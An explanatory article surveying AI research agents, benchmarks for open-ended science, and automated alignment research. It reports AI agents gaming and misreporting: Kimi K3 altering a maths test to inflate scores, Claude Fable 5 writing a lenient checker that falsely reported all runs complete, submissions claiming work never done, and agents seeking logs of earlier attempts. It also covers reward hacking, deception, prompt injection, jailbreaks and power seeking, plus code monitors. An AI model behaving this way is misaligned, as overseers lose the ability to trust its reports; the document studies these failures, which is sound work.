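### A controller with rubrics: The Agentic Scientist

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana AI's successor to that system, which came out in October. A project needs a basic program to improve, a second program that scores each attempt, and rules about what an attempt may change. People can write these themselves or have an agent draft them from a short brief, but the agent's drafts may not work for larger tasks.

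The controller assigns research cycles to workers that run in parallel. At the start of a cycle, an ideation agent, which isn't allowed to run experiments, reads the results so far and writes a testable hypothesis, a plan and a rubric for the work. An execution agent then writes the code, tests it and collects evidence for each item in the rubric. At the end of the cycle, the worker shares its conclusions with the others, so this design also has a shared record.

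When the budget runs out, the controller picks the highest-scoring program that works correctly. Other agents run ablations on it, and a writing agent drafts a paper with a list that links each claim to its source. An auditing agent compares the draft with the data and sends back claims that the data don't fully support.

A program replaces a worker's previous best if it runs correctly and scores higher, even if it doesn't meet the whole rubric. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes a controller that relies more directly on its reviewers. Reviewer agents score the work on each criterion, and the controller compares the scores with set thresholds to decide whether the work passes.

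### The guided paper and the autonomous projects

The Agentic Scientist worked with human researchers on its one conference paper, which concerns error diffusion, a way to train neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method of passing errors back through the network layer by layer. The researchers chose the topic, the tests and the initial rubrics, one of which banned backpropagation in disguise. The system worked out how to extend error diffusion from two categories to many, and its networks correctly classified 96.7% of handwritten digits and 61.7% of small photographs. The researchers then moved the method to a different kind of problem, controlling simulated robots, and the system adapted it.

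Before submission, the researchers checked the code, results and references. The draft claimed the new method significantly outperformed the standard one on some tasks, which they changed to say the two performed equally well. They removed citations that didn't support the text and added the original work on error diffusion, which the system had missed. They inserted 664 words and deleted 405. Reviewers at the ALIFE 2026 conference gave the paper a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and the organisers accepted it as a talk. This shows the system can be useful to experts who check its work.

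The evidence for the autonomous projects is weaker. Lange and colleagues ran 70 of them, using 14 combinations of model and coding harness on each of five tasks that people had prepared. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from 2025, reviewed the resulting papers. Newer models generally got higher scores. Changing the harness made little difference, perhaps because all the harnesses worked under the same controller, which may have reduced the differences between them. By contrast, changing the harness nearly doubled GPT-5.4's score on CORE-Bench, where the model reran published code.

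Three separate case studies give a better idea of what the system can do alone. In one, Claude Opus 5 started from a published paper and its code. The paper's method converts a document into small changes to a model's weights, so the model can answer questions about the document without the text in its context window. With long documents, the model mixed up facts from different parts. Claude found that using the question to choose which part's changes to apply raised accuracy from at most 51.7% to 90.8%, and further adjustments raised it to 98.0%. Claude had to understand both the method and the code to do this. However, the test was artificial, with a few numbers hidden in long texts.

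In another case study, Claude Opus 5 designed a search method that matched or beat a standard one on five of seven simulated robot tasks it hadn't seen during development. In the third, Claude Opus 4.7 improved a program that trains a small model to solve maths problems. The small model's best accuracy on a separate test rose from 47.8% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from combining techniques that other researchers had published.

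### What the ablations show

Lange and colleagues used the maths task to test parts of their system, with three runs for each setting. Two workers matched a single worker's best score in less than half the time, but four workers brought no further improvement. The researchers suggest that larger groups tend to pursue the same small changes.

They also stopped two workers from seeing each other's conclusions. Progress was slower and the weaker worker fell further behind, but the small difference in the best final scores wasn't statistically significant. With only three runs per setting, a modest benefit would be easy to miss.

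Both experiments kept the controller and the rubrics, so they don't show how much either one contributes. A test of the system's figure-drawing tool provides better evidence about the effect of checking. Removing the agents that inspect each diagram lowered the tool's overall score against human-drawn figures from 37.5 to 31.8, where 50 would mean a tie.

The rubrics also failed to detect a change that Kimi K3 made to the test in two of three runs on the maths task. The small model was supposed to answer each question once, but Kimi let it answer several times and counted the most common answer. This raised the score without improving the training. Neither the scoring program nor the rubrics had a rule against this, and the researchers found the change only by reading the programs themselves.

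### OpenScientist's five biomedical cases

OpenScientist, an open-source system for biomedical research, keeps its findings in a file that it updates after each cycle. It usually runs for ten cycles. In the March preprint *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), experts assessed the system's work on four main cases, which it carried out using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The version published in Nature Medicine in November covers five cases, according to Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026).

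| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease in 325 people | Chose the same best marker as human analysts |
| Predicting survival from blood proteins in 500 people | Scored 0.796, compared with 0.615 using only age and sex |
| Brain cells with tangles, a sign of Alzheimer's disease | Proposed a mechanism involving acidity inside the cells |
| Progression of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | Three of four hypotheses held up in a second group of patients |
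| Blinded comparison of protein data | Agreed with an independent human analysis |

Each survival score is roughly the share of pairs in which the model correctly predicted which person would die first, so guessing would score 0.5. The fifth case has the strongest design because the researchers specified the comparison in advance.

Getting the right answer in the first case took ten runs and a lot of correction. OpenScientist initially read empty cells in the data file as zeros, so it counted people who had no brain scan as having a negative scan. It also treated duplicate records as different people. The researchers fixed these problems by cleaning the data and rewriting their instructions. They noticed the errors because they knew the study well, and somebody less familiar with it might have published the results of the first run.

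In the brain-cell case, OpenScientist treated thousands of cells from eight donors as independent samples, much like counting 12 wells on one plate as 12 experiments. It mentioned this problem and checked whether the results were consistent across donors, but it didn't suggest a better statistical method. It also built its explanation partly on a gene whose activity fell by only about 1%, because the change was statistically significant. Kosmos had the same weakness.

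As a test in the myeloma case, the researchers gave OpenScientist a second copy of the data in which they had shuffled the labels for each patient's disease stage, so any pattern linking genes to stages was meaningless. OpenScientist found 582 gene differences in the shuffled data, compared with 6,653 in the real data. The preprint's results section reports that three hypotheses lost their support, as they should have, but its discussion section says that some hypotheses still had statistical support in shuffled data.

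OpenScientist detected that something was wrong with the shuffled copy but did not identify the problem. It recommended analysing the data again in a different way "to recover biological signal". The shuffled copy contained no such signal, so anyone who followed this advice would have been trying new methods until a false pattern appeared.

A run typically costs less than $10 and takes minutes, and the experts estimated that it saves weeks or months. Frontier points out that none of the cases compared what researchers discover with and without the system.

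### What a better harness can fix

These systems have made progress on keeping a long project coherent. Kosmos can coordinate about 200 agent runs, and its collaborators reported that the number of valuable findings kept growing through 20 cycles, the most they tested. Linking claims to their sources also helps people find mistakes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) recommends also linking every result to the hypothesis that led to it.

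A traceable claim can still be wrong. Every statement in Kosmos's reports had a source, but 8 of the 19 synthesis statements were inaccurate. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automatic way to tell reliably whether a claim is accurate, new and important. Zitnik notes that in biology, even testing a claim is slow and expensive, and the result may only partly answer the question.

Some of the remaining problems look fixable. OpenScientist writes its final report from summaries, so mistakes in the summaries can carry over. Its developers suggest giving the report-writing agent direct access to the data and sources. Researchers have also seen an agent change the test, which rubrics could forbid. That would stop this trick, but people would still have to anticipate others.

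Letting scientists step in earlier also helps. The 2025 version of Kosmos gave them no way to redirect a run once it had started. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists choose which hypotheses to pursue as the project proceeds, and a separate agent answers their questions about what the system has done. A specialist could then stop a bad interpretation before dozens of later tasks depend on it.

### Choosing a question

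People set the direction in all of these projects. They gave Kosmos and OpenScientist their objectives and The AI Scientist its subfield, and at Chalmers they decided what kinds of question the yeast laboratory could investigate. These choices matter because an agent can carry out a project well and still produce little of value if the question wasn't worth asking.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tested how much of this choice an agent could make. The instructions suggested only a broad area, societal problems that someone could study with open data. GPT-6.1 Sol then followed a set procedure:

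1. It wrote down the first three ideas that came to mind and marked them as obvious.
2. It listed at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, and looked for people in other fields who could now make a judgement that they couldn't make before.
3. It wrote at least 12 questions, and revised or dropped any whose answer followed from definitions, that didn't need the technology, or that had no public data to check the answer against.
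4. It sent its five favourites to GPT-6 Astra for criticism.
5. It scored the questions on qualities such as impact, novelty and unpredictability, and chose the one with the highest total.

In Fujimura's five consecutive runs, an agent went from choosing a question to finishing a paper without research advice from people. Claude Opus 5.5 reran each study from its records and found problems of interpretation in every first draft, and the agent then fixed them. Other AI models judged the five papers to be at or near workshop level. Fujimura reports all five runs, whereas Yamada and colleagues chose which three papers to submit.

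In the earlier development runs, small hints seem to have strongly influenced the agent's choice of questions. In one run, the instructions set the field as computer science and limited the agent's storage and computing time. Of its 15 candidate questions, 7 were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, so it seems to have taken topics from its own working conditions. For the next run, Fujimura removed the field, suggested societal problems and told the agent not to base topics on its limits. Of the 15 questions from that run, 14 were about societal problems. Two runs with nearly the same instructions produced seven matching pairs of questions, although neither run had access to the other's list. These weren't controlled experiments, but the shifts in topic were large.

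Persistence also matters, because a good question may look unpromising for a while. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a group of agents in which a supervisor agent reviews the others' proposals and makes them keep to a chosen direction for a minimum period. The supervisor is not allowed to propose directions itself, which helps keep the group's work varied.

Models made nearly all the judgements in Fujimura's evaluation. The agent scored its own questions, and AI reviewers assessed the papers, so the results don't show whether specialists would have wanted the answers. Human ratings of ideas can also mislead. Fujimura cites a large study in which human judges rated models' research ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, but that advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

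## Grading open-ended research

Papers like those by Fujimura's agent are hard to grade because nobody has answered their questions before. Graders have no known answer to check them against, as they would for a physics calculation, and no published number, as they would for a reproduction.

A model can grade open-ended research by scoring it against a list of conditions. People can also grade it, either as peer reviewers or because they have already worked on the same question. Some researchers instead choose tasks with a hidden answer, such as a real result the model being tested hasn't seen or a law built into a simulated world.

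### Rubrics scored by a model

A scientist who doesn't know the answer to a question can usually still list what a good answer must include. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from such lists. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 studies that nobody had published, to their knowledge, as follow-ups to their own papers. One study would measure how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

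Claude Opus 5 drafted detailed instructions and rubrics from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits. An agent gets the original paper, its code and data, and every condition it has to meet. It runs the study and submits a paper with its own code and logs. One rubric covers integrity, which includes whether each number in the paper appears in a log. The other covers the required files and the scientist's standard of success.

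None of the 135 submissions met every condition.

| Model | Submissions that passed the integrity rubric (of 15) | Requirements met on the other rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 44% |

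A submission could fail the integrity rubric for carelessness as easily as for fabrication. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, and 68 claimed work the agent had never done. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of formulas at two settings each but left four of those runs out of its schedule. It then wrote a checker that compared the finished runs with the schedule instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews. Lee and colleagues found this kind of lenient checking in 58 of the 64 logs they read.

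None of the 135 submissions passed, but this makes the results look worse than they were, because one missed requirement fails a whole submission. On a hypothetical rubric with 50 requirements, an agent with a 98% chance of meeting each one would meet them all only 36% of the time. Nearly every submission lacked some required record, such as a plan written before the experiments, but 83 also missed the scientific targets.

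GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times. To check its grades, the scientists wrote criticisms of anonymous papers by three of the agents. The grades matched all 41 of the scientists' judgements of whether a paper had met its goal. The rubrics covered 94% of the weaknesses that the scientists would raise as reviewers, and the grades agreed with 83% of those. For scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64%. One scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method, but the model had given the same paper full marks for comparing its method with earlier ones.

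That check used only criticisms, so a grader that failed everything would also have agreed with the scientists. The papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the check can't show whether GPT-6 Astra favours its own work, which it ranked first.

Grading a paper repeatedly with the same model averages out random variation but leaves any bias in place. Gemini 4 Argon gave Fujimura's five papers an average of 5.4 out of 10, while Muse Wonder gave them 4.1. When either model reviewed the same paper twice, its scores differed by only about half a point. A developer who used only one of the models would get consistent scores and wouldn't know that the other model's were different.

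### Peer review and selective reporting

Peer reviewers can judge whether a paper's argument is coherent, which rubrics measure poorly. But reviewers disagree a great deal, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS has measured how much.

In 2014, the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

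Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on 882 papers from 2021. The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and would have disagreed on 35% if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted and accepted about 15% of those the other rejected.

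So the process is only somewhat better than a lottery. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for harsh and generous markers, is opinion that other reviewers don't share. They also found that, seven years later, accepted papers' scores had no relation to their citation counts, though rejected papers with higher scores did tend to have more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones. A rejection of an AI system's paper would therefore be more informative than an acceptance.

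Selective reporting makes an acceptance weaker still. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that generating a paper is now cheap, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. Suppose every paper is poor and noise alone gives each one a 10% chance. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance among 20 submissions is:

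1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

A developer that submits 20 papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, will probably have at least one acceptance to announce, and two on average. A 10% chance is plausible, given that two NeurIPS committees accepted 15% of each other's rejected papers, though some of those were good papers that the other committee had missed.

A single acceptance can be evidence that a system is weak if the rest of its submissions failed. Suppose a weak system gets 10% of its papers accepted, a strong one gets 40%, and each submits 20. Both will very likely get at least one paper accepted, so an announcement of only that fact does little to distinguish them. If the developer adds that the other 19 papers failed, the weak system becomes a far better explanation, because it gets exactly one acceptance 27% of the time and the strong system does so about one time in 2,000.

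Some researchers report their failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a paper autonomously. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a venue that required AI systems as first authors. The AI Scientist's developers disclosed that only one of their three workshop submissions scored high enough to pass. These samples are too small to estimate an acceptance rate, but readers can see how many attempts were made for each success.

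Even a full count of submissions wouldn't measure whether the work is sound. Conference reviewers have a few hours per paper and usually don't rerun the code. A reviewer who saw only Claude Fable 5's finished paper would have been unlikely to notice the four missing runs.

### Predicting results the model hasn't seen

Researchers can describe a completed experiment, have a model predict the result, and grade the prediction against what happened. This works only if the model has not read the result.

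*SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025, by which time the tested models had finished training. Each question describes the experiment's system, conditions and measurements. Models choose from a list of outcomes on some questions, write a prediction on others, and give a number on the hardest.

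Gemini 3 Pro predicted 25% of the experimental results correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 23% and GPT-5.2 21%. Human specialists got about 20% right, but they were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought nobody could predict the result without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they considered it predictable. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% even when they reported high confidence. A laboratory could therefore use the specialists' predictions to skip some experiments, but it couldn't tell which of the models' predictions to trust.

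Accuracy rose by about 3% on average when the models received background facts selected by experts. It usually fell when they had to write their own background first, so they were evidently weak at choosing the relevant facts. Removing facts from the experts' list made a model less accurate even when it already knew them, which suggests that having a fact in the context window helps even if the weights contain it.

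These models are about a year old, and newer ones may have been trained on the studies, so a cutoff date protects a test only for a while. To address this, *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) uses papers from the previous six months. It also keeps the models offline so that they can't look up the answers. Given only the topic and research question of each of 45 materials-science papers, GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of about 0.70 against the papers' conclusions.

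That looks far better than 25%, but the scoring is more generous because a prediction earns credit for each claim that matches, even if others don't. For a study of plastic reinforced with plant fibres, GPT-5.4 predicted the main relationships correctly but also predicted an optimum level that the paper didn't report. GPT-5 graded the predictions and also wrote the research questions from the full papers, so the wording of the questions may give away some of the answer.

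Any prediction test favours expected results. A model that always predicted what most specialists would expect could do well on ordinary studies while missing every surprising result, even though surprising results are often what make an experiment worth doing.

### Simulated worlds with hidden laws

Researchers can rule out memorised answers by inventing the thing to be discovered. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) describes a benchmark that generates simulated systems, called worlds, from secret starting numbers. In one world, two animal populations seem to compete. The agent can measure both populations and change the supply of nutrients, but it can't see that each population eats its own hidden resource and drains the other's.

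The agent has a limited budget for experiments. It might start the populations at different levels, hold one constant, or use some of the budget to measure a hidden quantity at one moment. It then writes equations in a simple language that the benchmark provides, and standard software estimates the coefficients. This separates finding the form of a law from estimating its coefficients.

Only the agent's final equations are graded, on tests it never sees. These tests cover conditions outside the range the agent could easily explore, interventions it may not have been able to buy, and runs up to ten times as long. For most worlds, the typical error must be less than a tenth of the natural spread of the measurements, even on the hardest group of tests. If a population's spread is 50 animals, the typical error must be below 5. Equations that look different from the true ones still pass if they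 predict well enough.

| Model | Worlds solved (of 80) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 49–70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 37–58% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 | 21–41% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 20–39% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 20–39% |
| GLM 5.3 | 22 | 19–38% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 | 15–33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 14–31% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 14–31% |

In most of the failures, the agents had collected enough data but drawn the wrong law from it. Ji and colleagues took the experiments from each of the 490 failed attempts and supplied the true equations with the coefficients left blank. In 268 cases, the software could fill in the coefficients well enough to pass.

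The models sometimes solved most of a problem. In a network of twelve connected parts, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek both identified all 16 connections. GPT-6 Astra also found that the connections level off at high values, and it passed. DeepSeek assumed the relationships were linear, and its error was ten times as large.

Agents also relied too much on a good fit. In a world with two populations, DeepSeek revised its equations and cut the error on its own data by 76%. But the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126, because one population in the new equations grew without limit under conditions DeepSeek hadn't tried. Claude made a similar mistake in Schwartz's physics project when it adjusted parameters until the plots agreed.

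A further experiment tested whether agents could apply a law from one world in another. Agents that had a correct program for one world solved a related world in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. When the researchers replaced the mechanism that the worlds shared, the advantage almost disappeared (2 of 42 against 1 of 64). This is encouraging evidence that models can reuse a mechanism where it applies, though most attempts failed.

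No model can have read about these worlds in training. In many of the domains, the generator also discards any world whose equations match one of 300 named laws. Ji and colleagues plan to release the starting numbers of the 80 worlds, which would spoil those worlds for future tests, but anyone can generate new ones.

*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, tests agents in five invented worlds whose secret laws of chemistry, physics and other sciences differ from Earth's. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, so the team had to isolate each run. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two, but neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

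Rowstron and Chadha's scoring is generous. They count the best of three runs in each world, so a model that solves a world 40% of the time would appear to solve it 78% of the time. They also don't deduct points for false rules, which rewards a model for listing every rule it can think of. They acknowledge this and want to add penalties.

Research is also easier in a simulated world than in a real laboratory. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, the true law can always be expressed in the language provided, and the budget is always large enough to find it. A scientist has neither guarantee and usually has to deal with many conflicting papers as well.

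### Shadow evaluation

Kirgis and colleagues tried a more direct approach in August 2026. They gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and had the papers' authors grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their paper.

The first paper, Personas, asked whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The second, TabPFN, concerned models that make predictions from tables, such as hospital records. When new patients differ from earlier ones, these models can become less accurate without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly.

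Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for computing, and full web access. It could use a second agent and three outside AI tools to review its drafts. The authors set the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The organisers intervened to work around a software bug, add the sixth day after both agents had submitted drafts that the agents themselves rated below acceptance, and request a more readable rewrite.

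The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They also wrote literature reviews that impressed the authors, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own early ones. But Kirgis and colleagues describe five ways in which the agents went wrong after that.

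The agents had poor judgement about what a publishable paper needs. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The Personas agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which could overstate how well it had controlled the trait.

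In fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but the criticism didn't lead them to new ideas.

The agents also failed to abandon dead ends. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed its approach after that, though it had more than 100 hours left.

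Both also spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time limit and budget, to check whether the harness had caused the earlier failures. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found and used a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas the Claude agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. The team judged that it made no novel contribution and repeated nearly all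 of the earlier failures.

### How far to trust the shadow evaluations

Two papers are a very small sample, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the evaluation. Even people who know a subject equally well disagree about quality, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found that co-authors ranked their joint papers differently about a third of the time. Still, scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 aren't borderline, and Kirgis and colleagues have released the full reviews.

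The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent into presenting its failure as a discovery. A human researcher whose project failed could have said so and moved on.

Six days is much less than the months the original authors spent. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the original authors complained about which experiments were run, not how many. The follow-up studies in Lee and colleagues' test had no time limit, and the same agent's longer runs in those studies scored no better than its shorter ones.

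The team also disclosed its own views. Some of its leading members are known for thinking that AI is unlikely to improve itself rapidly to superintelligence in the near future, and a finding that agents can't do open-ended research would fit that view. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the results, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that they recruited collaborators who don't all agree with them and would like to have opponents of their view on the core team next time. Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%. Most of them also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen.

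The co-authors continued to disagree afterwards about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents settled on a belief early and couldn't abandon it. The logs don't show which explanation is right, though the answer would matter to anyone trying to train a better agent.

The team planned to repeat the evaluation with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. No follow-up seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In the nearest substitute, Lee and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 met 80% of the scientists' requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 met 60%. Today's models would probably write better papers than the two the team rejected, but nobody has shown that the team would accept them.

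The two studies seem to conflict on Claude Opus 4.8's honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the model to misrepresent results, while all 15 of its submissions failed Lee and colleagues' integrity rubric. This is probably partly because the rubric also counts accidental mismatches between paper and code. The shadow agents also had instructions to double-check their helpers' work, and they caught five invented or misreported results that way.

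Using questions about unpublished findings protects strongly against contamination, because the findings are neither in the training data nor on the web. But each question soon loses this protection, once the findings are published. The Personas paper is already public, so a fair test of the next generation of models will need new papers and authors willing to spend days on a review.

### Which methods test synthesis

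Prediction tests and simulated worlds each test only part of synthesis. In SciPredict, a model has to combine a description of an experiment with background knowledge, but it doesn't have to find sources or resolve conflicts between them, and a lucky guess scores as well as a good argument. In a simulated world, an agent has to infer a law from many experiments, but all of its evidence comes from one simulator in one format. SciConBench tests the synthesis of many papers in a clean room that hides the published review from the agent, but it can do so only because experts have already written the conclusion.

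The follow-up studies in *Into the Unknown* require the agent to combine a paper with its code, its data and new results that the agent produces. The rubrics work well for checking that each piece is present and honestly reported, but less well for judging whether the pieces support the conclusion. The model's judgments of scientific quality often differed from the scientists'. Peer reviewers judge the argument but rarely see the underlying evidence.

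Shadow evaluation is the best test of synthesis among these methods, because the grader knows the question well and can inspect both the argument and the work behind it. But a rejection can have causes other than poor synthesis. GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of money before it had properly tested its best idea, which is a failure of planning. The agent's claim that no internal signal could work is a failure of synthesis, because it had the results and drew a conclusion they didn't support.

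Researchers could separate the two by giving an agent all the finished experiments from an unpublished study, including failed ones, and having the study's authors grade only the agent's conclusions. This would remove engineering and budgeting from the test. It would also cost much less than a six-day project, so the sample could be larger than two.

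## Automated research on known alignment failures

The agents in the shadow evaluations handled the engineering but judged their own progress badly. They should do better when a test measures progress, and some AI safety problems have such a test.

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Researchers have identified many ways language models fail. A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees with it. A deceptive model states something it believes is false. Public benchmarks measure both failures. MASK, for example, elicits a model's beliefs and then checks whether the model contradicts them under pressure.

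A score like this is an alignment proxy, a measurement that researchers use as evidence of whether a model is aligned. Once they have a good proxy, researchers can work on reducing the failure by repeatedly choosing a training method, running it and checking the score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 carry out this process. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released the study in August.

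### How the agents worked

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures and matched each with a small open model that had plenty of room to improve. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature and wrote a short recipe for every method they found. Five more agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web and picks a method.
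2. It writes a short paper describing the method and its data, before it has any results.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
4. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to read.

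Checking the paper against the code guards against the mismatches that Lee and colleagues often found in agents' work.

Three to five benchmarks measure each failure. The score on each is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 40%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

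### Results on the ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first release of the same study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chart the best result for each failure. They also reran the chosen methods on larger models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
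| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | 3.7× |
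| Power seeking | Does harmful or covert things to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

These figures are slightly inflated, because each is the best of between 44 and 221 noisy scores.

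The agents also had to preserve the model's other abilities. The evaluator tested general knowledge, school maths and instruction-following, and rejected any model that was clearly worse than the original on any of them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* states that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. Each drop was within the margin of error, but only because the check used 200 test prompts and so could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chance alone would be unlikely to lower all ten scores. Knowledge scores held up in eight cases and maths scores in seven. The later version of the paper describes general ability as "largely" preserved.

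An agent that tries 150 methods will tend to push up to the limit of whatever a check allows. In two longer runs, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, twelve agents spent a week on each model, working on ten failures at once. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, so the researchers rejected any version that refused more harmless requests than the original did. On the smaller model, this rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections, including the highest-scoring attempt, and the best accepted attempt was right at the limit.

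### Tests the agents hadn't seen

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The improvement also held on the larger models, some from other developers. The largest had about 14 billion parameters.

The Petri tool provides a harder test, in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Chen and colleagues didn't use these ratings to choose the methods for the ten separate failures. On prompt injection, the rating after three turns fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to 1. On deception, it fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28% of the way. The winning method for deception had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, so much of that improvement was probably specific to them.

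Using several benchmarks at once helped a great deal. When one team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

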